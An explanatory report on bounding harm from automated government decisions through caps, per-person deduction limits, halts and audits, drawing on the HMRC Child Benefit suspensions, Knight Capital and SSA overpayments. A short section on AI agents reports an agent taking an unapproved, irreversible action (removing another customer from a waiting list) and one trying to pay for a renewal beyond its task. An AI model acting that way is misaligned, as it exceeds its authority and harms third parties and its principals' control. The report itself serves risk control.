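# Limiting the damage of automated government decisions with caps, automatic halts and sampled audits

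## What the blast radius of an automated decision is

Government agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money and whose payments stop. An automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without an official judging that case. Many are adverse actions, which take something from the person through a denial, suspension, termination, debt or deduction. A wrongful decision is one that the law or the facts of the case do not support. The blast radius is the total harm one error can do before someone notices it, stops it and corrects it.

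Software engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives. In slides on the design of cloud computing systems, Amazon Web Services (2025) defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or a faulty change. *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, a paper in the same field, includes both how much of the system a failure reaches and how long recovery takes. Public administration also has to include how much each person loses, since a wrongful demand for $40 and one for $40,000 both count as a single error. The number of people affected can be large. In 2025 the UK tax authority suspended Child Benefit for about 23,800 claimants after a match against travel records, and about 14,400 of them were eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, Marks (2026).

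### Why automated errors differ from clerical ones

Officials working by hand make many mistakes. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that in 2022 nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, either rested on an incorrect human decision or went out without proper notice. Even so, automation is a concern because automated errors tend to have one cause and so occur together.

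Suppose an agency sends 5,000 debt notices a week, prepared by a hundred clerks who handle fifty each. Each clerk gets 2% wrong, which is one notice a week, or 100 across the office. If one clerk misunderstands a rule and starts getting 20% wrong, that clerk's wrongful notices rise from one to ten, and the office total rises from 100 to 109. If software prepares all 5,000 notices and its code contains the same mistake, the total rises from 100 to 1,000. The clerks would do as much damage only if all hundred made the same mistake in the same week. A misprinted manual could cause that, but a hundred clerks would read it, and one of them might object.

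Software repeats the same error until someone changes it. In Australia, a law passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before altering their income support. The computer system went on cancelling payments under the old logic, a failure described in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that this affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. That is only about 36 people a month, but even a low-volume fault can do serious harm if it runs for more than two years.

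The speed of automated decisions matters because complaints arrive slowly. If people have 28 days to dispute a notice, the hypothetical agency can send four weekly batches, containing 4,000 wrongful notices in total, before the first deadline passes.

An error in an automated system has a large blast radius when many cases share its cause. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, list several sources of wrong decisions. Code that misstates the law, or a model trained on biased or irrelevant data, affects everyone whose case passes through it, while an inaccurate record about one person normally harms only that person. In *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation*, an Information Age article on Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, the law lecturer Anna Huggins says that a flawed decision-making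 logic "will be applied systematically".

A shared cause does make a fault easier for the agency to detect. If each of the 5,000 notices had its own independent 2% chance of being wrongful, the weekly count would average 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, and would fall between 80 and 120 in roughly nineteen weeks out of twenty, so chance would not explain a count of 1,000. Anyone who measured the true error rate would see the fault at once, but agencies often do not measure it.

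### The harm formula

A short formula gives the size of the damage:

**harm = decisions per week × share wrongful × weeks until halted × harm per case, less what is repaired**

Suppose the invented agency's notices now go out automatically, and a faulty data match raises the wrongful share from 2% to 20%. The agency then sends 5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000 wrongful notices a week. Nobody detects the fault for 15 weeks, by which time there are 15,000 wrongful notices. The average one demands $1,200, so the harm before any repair is 15,000 × $1,200 = $18 million. At the normal 2%, the same 15 weeks would have produced 1,500 wrongful notices and $1.8 million of harm, so the fault accounts for the other $16.2 million.

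The last term is easy to overestimate, because an agency has to find a wrongful decision before it can correct it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, model recoverability as the probability of detecting a harm in time multiplied by the probability of then remedying it. (They use "blast radius" more narrowly, to mean the exposure an action can reach, and multiply it by probability and severity to get expected harm.) If the invented agency traces 80% of the wrongful demands by value and reverses 75% of what it traces, it repairs 60% of the harm, or $10.8 million, and people who did not owe the money still bear the remaining $7.2 million.

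A system can also be designed with almost no way to repair its errors. In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, launched a border watch-list system called Helios without a dedicated way to report wrong records. Under the previous system, a team had corrected them in real time. Staff sent that team 87 correction requests in the first ten days, but it could no longer amend the records, according to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a notice from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025. Meanwhile, inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, and the same traveller can be stopped again on the next trip if nobody corrects the record.

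The Helios case also shows where the formula is weakest. Detention at a border and the distress of a false accusation have no obvious price. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between such different harms, and that setting one hides a value judgement inside a constant. The $1,200 in the example covers only the sum wrongly demanded, not the missed rent or the hours on the telephone. An average also conceals the worst cases. Martin and colleagues write that after an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, some reported fines as high as $100,000. An agency using the formula should separately count the harms it cannot price, and look at the largest individual losses as well as the mean.

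The terms often get worse together, so treating them as independent is a further simplification. An office with enough staff to correct 100 wrongful notices a week will not keep up with 1,000, so the share it corrects falls just as the share of notices that are wrongful rises. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a term from banking. In their simulation, where an attack on an AI system worsens every factor at once, expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages. Their parameters are illustrative, so the figure can't be applied to debt notices, but multiplying figures from ordinary weeks would likewise understate the harm in a bad week.

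### Which control acts on which factor

Because the terms multiply, an agency can reduce the total by reducing any one of them. A volume cap sets a hard limit on how many decisions, or how much money, a system may process in a given time. A per-person limit caps what automated action can take from one person. Reversible-first design puts steps the agency can undo before those it can't, such as a warning letter before a deduction.

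The time between the first wrongful decision and the system being stopped has two parts. The first, detection time, lasts until someone able to act knows of the fault. Sampled audits and control charts both shorten it. In a sampled audit, people fully re-examine a selected share of decisions. A control chart plots an error measure over time and separates ordinary variation from a real change. The second part is the delay between knowing of the fault and stopping the system. An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, removes most of this delay by stopping decisions when a measured signal crosses a preset threshold.

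| Term in the formula | Value in the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 5,000 | Volume cap |
| Share wrongful | 20% | Error prevention: testing, legal review, data checks |
| Weeks until halted: fault to discovery | 15 | Sampled audits, control charts |
| Weeks until halted: discovery to stop | Each extra week adds $1.2 million | Automatic halt |
| Harm per case | $1,200 | Per-person limits, reversible-first design |
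| Repair (subtracted) | Nothing by week 15 | Correction and refund procedures |

Combining modest controls can greatly reduce the damage, even if the data match remains just as faulty. With a cap of 1,000 notices a week, the same fault produces 200 wrongful notices a week, and 15 weeks cost $3.6 million instead of $18 million. If audits also uncover the fault by week three, the total falls to 600 wrongful notices and the cost to $720,000. Limiting each automated demand to $300 then keeps the cost to at most $180,000, one per cent of the original figure.

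These devices began in finance, manufacturing and software engineering, not in welfare or tax offices. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, to stop selling that triggered more selling. Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to show a factory when its process had changed. Staged releases and the error budget come from software reliability engineering. An error budget is the number of failures a team will tolerate in a given period, with an agreed consequence when it is used up. People in each of these fields accepted that faults would keep occurring, and asked how far a fault should be able to go before it was stopped.

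### Rule engines, predictive models and AI agents

"Automated" covers three kinds of software, and they go wrong differently.

A rule engine applies fixed, written rules, so the same input always gives the same output. If a rule is wrong, every case that meets its conditions comes out wrong. The damage can be very wide, but the agency can trace it by correcting the rule, running the old cases again and listing everyone whose result changes. Landau and colleagues want this reproducibility in any system whose decisions people may need to contest, and ask agencies to keep records of each version for that purpose.

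A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something the agency does not know, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. It gets some percentage of cases wrong even when built and used correctly, as Landau and colleagues note, so a wrong result is not in itself evidence of a fault. Its accuracy can also decline as conditions move away from those in the data behind it, which Martin and colleagues call data drift. Running old cases through an unchanged model returns the same scores, so somebody has to establish the facts case by case to find out who was wronged.

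An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle an invoice. Partway through, a subscription that the process depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to someone more senior. Conventional software stops because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay for it.

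An agent's possible errors, then, are no longer limited to what somebody wrote down. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its own user what they had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. Longer tasks also carry more risk. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps before anyone reviews the work. At a 1% chance per step, fifty steps give a probability of about 39%.

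Agents that run on the same underlying model share its weaknesses, so a hundred of them are not equivalent to a hundred clerks. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents does not dilute a shared fault. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of four allied countries, warns that a single error can cascade through connected agents and tools.

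### Bounding damage and preventing errors

Testing the data match before launch, or having a lawyer check the rules against the statute, would make the fault in the example less likely. An agency should take these preventive measures. An agency that also bounds damage assumes that some error will still get through, and limits the harm it can do. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, puts this assumption as "Everything fails, all the time" in the Amazon Web Services slides.

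Even a system with approval steps needs such bounds. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains why in the case of agents, whose actions can be safe one at a time but dangerous together. Somebody approving notices one by one could find each of the 1,000 wrongful ones plausible and pass them all. The paper proposes nested limits, with caps on request rates and budgets among the outer ones. OpenAI's guide measures an agent's "effective blast radius" as the harm still possible once the controls are in force.

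Bounds hold back correct decisions in ordinary weeks. At the normal error rate, a cap of 1,000 notices holds back 4,000 a week, of which 3,920 are correct. Martin and colleagues warn that heavy safeguards on every use of AI can entrench slow and error-prone manual systems, and they propose matching scrutiny to how much the software decides alone. That is a good argument against capping a tool that reads scanned forms, but a much weaker one against capping automated debts, where the software is at the most autonomous end of their scale.

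The more serious objection is that some harm cannot be undone. Using a model that assumes review cannot intercept an irreversible action, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection or reversal makes such harm acceptable, so it has to be prevented. An agency can withdraw a debt notice and refund the money, but a refund will not return a home that the family lost in the meantime. A fast halt may spare many people, but it comes too late for the first ones affected. A per-person limit does better because it applies before the decision takes effect. The software still makes the error, but it cannot take enough from anyone to make them lose their home.

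## Capping how many decisions can go out

A volume cap limits the damage from a fault even before anyone has detected it, though it does not make any decision more accurate. If an agency's data match breaks and nobody detects it, the agency still sends out no more notices than the cap allows.

### What a cap can count

The simplest cap limits the number of notices sent per hour or per week. An agency can also limit the size of each batch, the money demanded, the share of its caseload affected, or how far it departs from its usual volume. Each of these caps misses some problems. The settings below would suit the invented agency, which needs to send 5,000 debt notices a week.

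| What the cap limits | Possible setting | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Notices per week | 1,000 | A few very large demands |
| Notices per batch | 250 in one run | Many batches in quick succession |
| Money demanded | $1.2 million a week | A great many small demands |
| Share of the caseload | 1% of a district's claimants a month | Thousands of people, if the caseload is large |
| Departure from usual volume | Twice the average of a fixed earlier period | A fault that leaves the volume unchanged |

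A limit on unusual volume would miss the faulty data match in the running example, because the fault makes more of the notices wrongful without increasing their number. The number of notices and the total amount demanded need separate limits. If a fault multiplied every demand by ten, a weekly cap of 1,000 notices would still allow $12 million in demands, whereas a weekly cap of $1.2 million would stop the run after 100 notices. Fast software also needs an hourly limit, since it could otherwise use up the week's allowance within minutes on Monday, before anyone has opened a letter.

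Caps by share are common in data centres. Beckett (2026), an engineer, describes a cluster of computers that "tolerates 6% of workers offline". The remaining machines can take over the missing ones' work, but benefit claimants cannot do that for one another, so a small share of them may still be far too many people. Beckett also distinguishes caps like this from safety rules, such as never wiping a machine that still holds live data, and calls confusing the two a persistent mistake. An agency's managers may reasonably change a cap of 1,000 as evidence comes in, but they should not be as free to change a rule against deducting money from someone whose appeal is pending. The cap and the rule should therefore be kept in separate places with separate permissions.

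### Setting the cap from the capacity to correct

Wrongful decisions do the most lasting damage when they go out faster than staff can undo them. That gives a way to choose the number:

**cap = cases staff can reopen per week ÷ worst plausible share wrongful**

If staff can reopen 300 cases a week and the worst plausible error rate is 30%, the cap is 300 ÷ 0.30 = 1,000 notices a week. In the running example, that cap limits the fault to 200 wrongful notices a week, which staff could keep up with once they knew about the fault. Over the 15 weeks, there would be 3,000 wrongful notices instead of 15,000, and staff would need ten weeks to correct them instead of fifty.

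It is easy to be too optimistic about both inputs, which makes the cap too high. Staff must also reopen disputed notices that turn out to be correct, so the 300 has to include them. If a third of disputed notices are correct, only 200 of the 300 places go to people the agency has wronged, and the cap falls to about 670. The 30% has to be the error rate in a bad week. Dividing 300 by the ordinary error rate of 2% would give a cap of 15,000, three times the agency's whole output.

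The cap delays correct notices as well as wrongful ones. During the 15 faulty weeks it holds back 60,000 notices, of which 12,000 are wrongful and 48,000 correct, or four correct notices for each wrongful one. At $1,200 each, the correct notices represent $57.6 million that people do owe. The agency will collect much of that later, but some debtors will have moved or run out of money, and people who are still being overpaid will build up larger debts while their notices wait. After it repairs the fault, the agency also has to rerun the queued cases before releasing them, or the 12,000 wrongful notices will go out anyway.

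With 5,000 new cases a week, a permanent cap of 1,000 would never clear the queue. The agency could hire enough people to reopen 1,500 cases a week, which would support the full volume at a 30% error rate. Alternatively, if audits show that the error rate is very unlikely to exceed 6%, the existing staff, who can reopen 300 cases a week, can support 300 ÷ 0.06 = 5,000 notices a week. A cap set this way starts low and rises as the agency learns how often the system is wrong.

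### The Child Benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, did roughly the opposite in 2025. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a June report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC wanted to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming Child Benefit. In a pilot between March and December 2024, it sent the details of 200,000 claimants to the Home Office, which compared them with airline records and returned those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that these people still had jobs in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible.

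For the full rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, after the suspension. The experienced staff were not available, and managers thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC's chief executive told MPs in January that the aim had been to streamline the expansion and that the judgement was wrong, according to the transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). The travel data also now covered absences over five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun.

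HMRC opened between about 200 and 430 enquiries a week until mid-September 2025. It opened 1,438 in the week of 15 September, and the weekly number rose to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of that month it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. As of April 2026, the National Audit Office counted 9,010 of them (38%) as ineligible. Another 14,156 (59%) had either proved their eligibility or had their payments restored after a late payroll check.

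HMRC maintains that this was not automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension. But staff acted on the data match before seeing any evidence from the claimant, and a cap on volume would have worked the same way whether a person or a program issued the suspensions.

Telephone calls alerted HMRC. Claimants in the exercise made 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 2,798 in the week of 20 October. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act. By then MPs and journalists were raising cases, but the number of complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, which HMRC also watched, had not risen. HMRC's busiest week for new enquiries came after it knew that something was wrong. HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, records that HMRC decided on 29 October to bring back the employment check. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at about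 the same time.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 under an arrangement it called "hypercare". It capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters. HMRC restored the payroll check at the start and now gives claimants a month to respond before it suspends anything. A new group led by a director decides on further increases based on how the cases have gone, but the National Audit Office describes no error rate at which new enquiries would have to stop.

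According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. At a steady 100 a week since April, it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so HMRC was again increasing the volume before it knew most of the results. The notice period makes this less dangerous than it was in 2025.

### What a cap would have changed

Weekly figures from the National Audit Office imply that HMRC closed between about 150 and 320 enquiries a week from mid-September to late October, while it was opening thousands. If HMRC could put right 300 cases a week and 60% of claimants were eligible, the formula gives a cap of 500 a week, slightly above the busiest week in August.

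If HMRC had kept to 500 enquiries a week from mid-September until it stopped, it would have opened about 5,500 instead of about 24,000. At the same error rate, about 3,300 eligible claimants would have temporarily lost their payments, instead of the 14,400 that Marks reports. The estimate is rough, partly because claimants had a month to reply, so the number of closed cases may understate what staff could have handled. If staff could have corrected 600 cases a week, the cap would have been 1,000 and HMRC would have opened about 8,700 enquiries, a little over a third of the actual number.

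The 60% figure does not depend much on hindsight. In the pilot, 46% of the matches that HMRC investigated either involved eligible claimants or were removed by the payroll check. Somebody planning to suspend first and check later could therefore have expected 46% of claimants to be eligible, and would have needed a higher figure for the worst case.

The volume of calls is probably what exposed the fault, so a capped rollout might have hidden it for longer. But at 500 a week, HMRC would not have reached 24,000 enquiries until July 2026, so the cap would have reduced the number of suspensions unless it delayed discovery by more than eight months.

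Low volumes can also hide a fault that affects a small group. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin looked as if they had never returned. An HMRC official told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the pattern. Marks reports that in the full rollout, 744 of the 826 claimants there (90%) proved eligible. A cap would have limited how many of them lost payments, but someone would still have had to examine that group separately to find the cause.

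A rule about when to increase the volume might have helped as much as the cap itself. When HMRC scaled up in mid-September, it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and closed only about 240. To get reliable results, it would have had to wait for whole batches to close, because the first cases to close are not typical. Of the cases closed by the end of November, 8% were ineligible. By the end of February the figure was 41%, because ineligible claims took longer to confirm and many of the people concerned never replied. The November figure would have made the data match look almost worthless. In another programme, early results could be biased in the opposite direction and make a bad system look safe.

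A cap of 500 would have cost money, because HMRC would have found about 2,100 ineligible claimants by the end of October's enquiries instead of 9,300. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so continuing to pay the other 7,200 would have cost at least £190,000 for each week of delay. HMRC had hoped to save £128 million in the first year and now puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million. Marks expects the five-year total to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. Some of that shortfall comes from the pause and the cautious restart, which HMRC needed because the first attempt went so fast.

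A cap of 1% of the caseload would not have limited HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, so the cap would have allowed 69,000 suspensions, and HMRC suspended payments to only 0.3% of families.

### Where the cap has to sit

HMRC had no volume limit to test in 2025. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, had several limits on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how. Knight used a program called a router to divide each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the exchanges. A technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares bought and stopped when the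 customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and had not retested the old code. On 1 August, new orders activated the old function. The server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for them after they were complete, which produced 4 million trades. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

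Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and could not block an order. Other controls did block orders, but they checked orders before they reached the router, which was the part that had failed. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a crude comparison would have caught the router turning 212 incoming orders into millions of outgoing ones.

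In the US, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders once their total would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also stop orders that appear to be duplicates or that break price or size limits, either individually or over a short period. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC (2013) held that Knight's checks on erroneous orders should have operated immediately before the orders went to the market, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

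The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then, and the firm's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. An agency could easily make the same mistake by testing that its decision software respects the cap but not what happens when that software malfunctions.

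A cap therefore has to sit outside the system it limits, as close as possible to the point where a decision takes effect. For debt notices, that is the service that prints and posts letters, and for deductions it is the payment system. That service should keep its own count and refuse the 1,001st notice whatever the decision software requests. It should also refuse to send notices when it cannot count them. The people and programs that produce the notices should not be able to change the cap. This separation matters even more when an AI agent can operate the tools.

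Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion after erasing the disks of their entire content delivery network, the machines that keep copies of popular material close to users. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how an engineer tried to send one rack of these machines for erasure, but a bug in the query sent all of them. Staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. Google's site reliability book traces the error to an empty list of machines, which the software treated as every machine. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if a clerk requested the cases in one district but left the district code blank, and the software selected every case in the country.

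Programmers can fix a particular bug, but another tool may have a similar one. Perot and Schulman argue that it is easier to safeguard the automation than to fix everything that uses it. If the erasure service had refused any request for more than one rack, it would have stopped this one without anyone having to foresee the empty list. The Google book also describes a program that wiped a very large database because it treated a machine with an unused first disk as holding no data. Live copies elsewhere saved the data. HMRC's data match similarly treated a missing return flight as a sign that someone had emigrated.

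### How caps fail

The easiest way round a cap is to split the work, and software can do this without anyone intending to evade the cap. Knight's 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would have let almost all of them through. An agency with a limit of 1,000 notices per batch can send five batches in an afternoon. A weekly limit of 1,000 that resets at midnight on Sunday allows 1,000 notices on Sunday evening and 1,000 more on Monday morning. A cap on the total sent over the previous seven days closes both gaps, provided it covers every system that can issue a notice.

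Exemptions are harder to resist because each one has a sensible reason. Knight's control on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that type. Agencies will want to exempt urgent fraud cases, or the rerun of a batch that failed. Exempting a rerun is particularly unwise, since the failure suggests that something may already be wrong with the software. If an exemption is unavoidable, the exempted notices should still count towards the total, leaving less room for others.

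Limits also fail when they are set too high to stop anything. The same price control at Knight allowed orders up to 9.5% away from the market price, so it could not stop errors that moved prices by less. An agency may be tempted to set its cap at whatever its printers can handle, or at next year's forecast. It can test a proposed limit by applying it to the 2025 Child Benefit figures, or to its own worst incident, and checking in which week the limit would have stopped the process.

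A limit based on recent volume can fail that test because it rises with the volume. Suppose HMRC had blocked any week with more than twice as many enquiries as the week before. The limit would have tripped in the week of 15 September, when the number rose from 268 to 1,438. If managers had approved that increase, which they had planned, the limit would never have tripped again. The next increases were 75% and 43%, followed by three of between 11% and 14%, which together took the weekly number from 1,438 to 5,240. A limit measured against a fixed period, such as August, would have stayed in force. Managers could still have overridden it, but they would have had to do so every week, with more evidence of the fault each time.

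A volume cap doesn't help when a fault produces wrong decisions slowly from the start. For example, any cap high enough for the agency's ordinary work would have let through all of Australia's unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments. The harm in such cases depends on how much each person can lose before somebody looks at their file.

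## Limiting what can be taken from one person

A volume cap counts decisions across a whole programme, so an agency can stay within it while taking a ruinous amount from one person. In April 2023 an employee of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, processed a disability claim incorrectly. SSA's system then treated six years of payments as duplicates and created a debt of $104,189. SSA withheld $61,000 that it owed the claimant and paid it only after an appeal, according to a 2025 audit report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Processing Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayments*. That debt would have counted as one notice under the invented agency's cap of 1,000 a week.

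Per-person limits work in four ways. A cap on the share of each payment that the agency may deduct slows the loss. A look-back period reduces the debt itself by restricting how far back the agency may recalculate. A debt threshold requires an official to decide the case once the total passes a set amount. An income floor protects a minimum sum from all deductions combined. The rules below include share caps, look-back periods and a related rule that cancels small debts.

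| Programme | Limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| UK Universal Credit | 15% of the basic allowance | Child maintenance, housing arrears, gas and electricity arrears |
| US Social Security | 50% of the monthly benefit | Fraud; lower rates by agreement |
| SNAP, share of payment | 10% of the monthly allotment or $10, whichever is more | 20% for intentional violations |
| SNAP, look-back period | Six years | None |
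| French family benefits, look-back period | Two years | Five years for fraud or misrepresentation |
| Australian social security, small debts | Waived if under A$250, indexed each July from 2026 | Decisions made before 20 March 2026 |

### A share of each payment

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people with low incomes. On 30 April 2025 the government lowered the normal cap on deductions for debts from 25% to 15% of the standard allowance, the basic amount before additions such as help with rent. The cap covers all of a household's debts together. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes deductions for these debts in a fixed order and stops when it reaches the cap, according to its *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026).

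The Social Security Administration (SSA) announced three rates in thirteen months for recovering overpayments from monthly benefits. By default, it had withheld the entire benefit until the person repaid the debt. In March 2024 it cut the rate to 10%, or $10 if that was more, as announced in SSA's *Social Security Eliminates Overpayment Burden for Social Security Beneficiaries* (2024). A year later, SSA's *Social Security to Reinstate Overpayment Recovery Rate* (2025) announced a return to 100%. SSA then settled on 50% for notices sent from 25 April 2025. That rate still applied in September 2026, when CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* reported that a woman in her mid-seventies had 30 days to repay before losing half her benefit.

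The Social Security Administration's (SSA) system applies the 50% withholding rate automatically, according to the staff instruction *Change to Title II Overpayment Default Benefit Withholding Rate to 50 Percent*. People whose notices predate the change keep the 10% rate if they have asked for a review and lost. But if they incur a new debt, the rate on all their debts rises to 50%. One small, wrongly assessed debt could therefore multiply the deduction for an old debt by five. Supplemental Security Income, a separate SSA benefit for people with very little money, kept its 10% rate throughout.

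SNAP's limit is harder to change because Congress put it in a statute. As PolicyRisk summarises the law, a state may not reduce a household's monthly allotment by more than 10% or $10, whichever is greater, unless it has found a household member ineligible. Guidance from USDA, the US agriculture department, raises the rate to 20% for intentional violations. The $10 minimum weakens the protection for households with the smallest allotments, since a household that receives $40 a month can lose a quarter of it.

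### A wrongful $6,000 debt

Suppose an agency wrongly decides that someone with an $800 monthly benefit owes $6,000, and starts deducting at once. Before correcting the mistake, it takes either the whole debt or the deduction rate × monthly benefit × months until correction, whichever is smaller.

| Rate | Monthly loss | Benefit left | Taken before a six-month appeal succeeds | Months to collect all $6,000 |
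|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $720 | $480 | 75 |
| 50% | $400 | $400 | $2,400 | 15 |
| 100% | $800 | $0 | $4,800 | 8 |

SSA's rules would stop the deductions while the appeal was pending, but they do not always work. The SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that SSA had prematurely collected about $49 million on debts created over two years, because employees had not recorded people's requests for a review or an explanation. The wait can also be longer than six months. For 17 of the 200 debts in the audit sample, such requests had taken between six and 31 months. After 31 months, an agency deducting 10% would have taken $2,480 of the $6,000, and an agency using either of the higher rates would have taken all of it.

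A low withholding rate keeps people who really owe money in debt for longer. At $80 a month, a $35,000 debt would take more than 36 years to repay. An August 2026 audit found that almost 18,000 people had died over two years while owing SSA a total of about $240 million (Arshad, 2026, *Social Security billed her $11,681 for overpayments made when she was 13*). SSA's chief actuary expected that raising the rate back from 10% to 100% would recover about $7 billion more over a decade.

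These costs are a better reason to let people repay faster if they choose, or to let an official set a higher rate after looking at someone's income, than to let software take half of a benefit by default. Cases are harder when the money would go to another vulnerable person. The lower UK cap would have inadvertently stopped some child maintenance deductions, according to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Child maintenance deductions from Universal Credit* (2025), so the government allowed those deductions to exceed it.

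### What happened when the rates changed

The UK change left claimants with more of their benefit. The average monthly deduction fell from £67 in May 2025 to £51 in November, according to DWP's *Universal Credit deductions statistics December 2024 to November 2025* (2026). That £16 fall comes to about £51 million a month across the 3.2 million households with deductions. By May 2026 the average was £53, because the allowance had risen, and 21% of all Universal Credit households were at the cap. Some creditors now wait longer because DWP first recovers its own advances, which are loans to claimants. This often leaves no room under the cap for debts to landlords, energy companies or other parts of government.

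There is no good evidence yet on whether hardship fell as a result. Food banks in the charity Trussell's network gave out fewer parcels in 2025 than at their 2023 peak, but Trussell (2026) attributes most of the fall to lower inflation and fewer job losses, and thinks policy changes had a limited effect. PoliticsHome (2024) reported an earlier YouGov poll for the charity, which found that 77% of Universal Credit claimants with deductions had run out of food in the previous month and could not afford more. People with deductions are already in debt, though, so the poll can't separate the effect of the deductions from the effect of being poor.

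The US recovery figures are no clearer. SSA recovered $4.9 billion in fiscal 2023, when full withholding was the default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration’s Programs*. In fiscal 2025, when the default was 10% for more than half the year, it recovered just over $4.4 billion, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Cost-benefit Analysis of Processing Low-dollar Overpayments* (2026). The lower withholding rate may explain some of the difference, but the 2025 audit estimated that SSA had overstated its recoveries for fiscal 2022 and 2023 by $904 million, partly because its system counted deleted debts as repaid. If half that error was in fiscal 2023, it would account for nearly all the apparent decline.

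KFF Health News quotes Kathleen Romig, a former US Social Security Administration official, who expected the 50% rate to make housing, food and health care harder to afford. Her prediction is plausible, but nobody in the article had measured the effect.

### How far back a debt can reach

A cap on the rate of recovery does not cancel a wrongful debt. In 2023 SSA's system spread one man's 2021 earnings evenly across the year, although he had not worked every month, and created a debt of $4,639 that he did not owe. He did not appeal, and SSA withheld benefits to recover it. A 10% rate would only have taken the money more slowly. It might also have made the error harder to find, since people are more likely to complain about a missing payment than about a small deduction. The audit estimated that SSA had recovered more than 20,000 debts that people did not owe, worth about $196 million, though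 it extrapolated those figures from a handful of cases in its sample.

A look-back period can make the debt smaller. If the wrongful $6,000 consists of $100 a month for five years, a two-year limit reduces it to $2,400. France has a two-year limit for family benefits, which rises to five years if the claimant committed fraud or misrepresented the facts, according to Service-Public's *Should family benefits be repaid if they are wrongly paid?*. SNAP's six-year limit would not reduce this five-year debt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required states to go back at least 12 months from when they discovered an overpayment but no more than six years, and the 2019 text in the online edition, the eCFR, kept the six-year limit.

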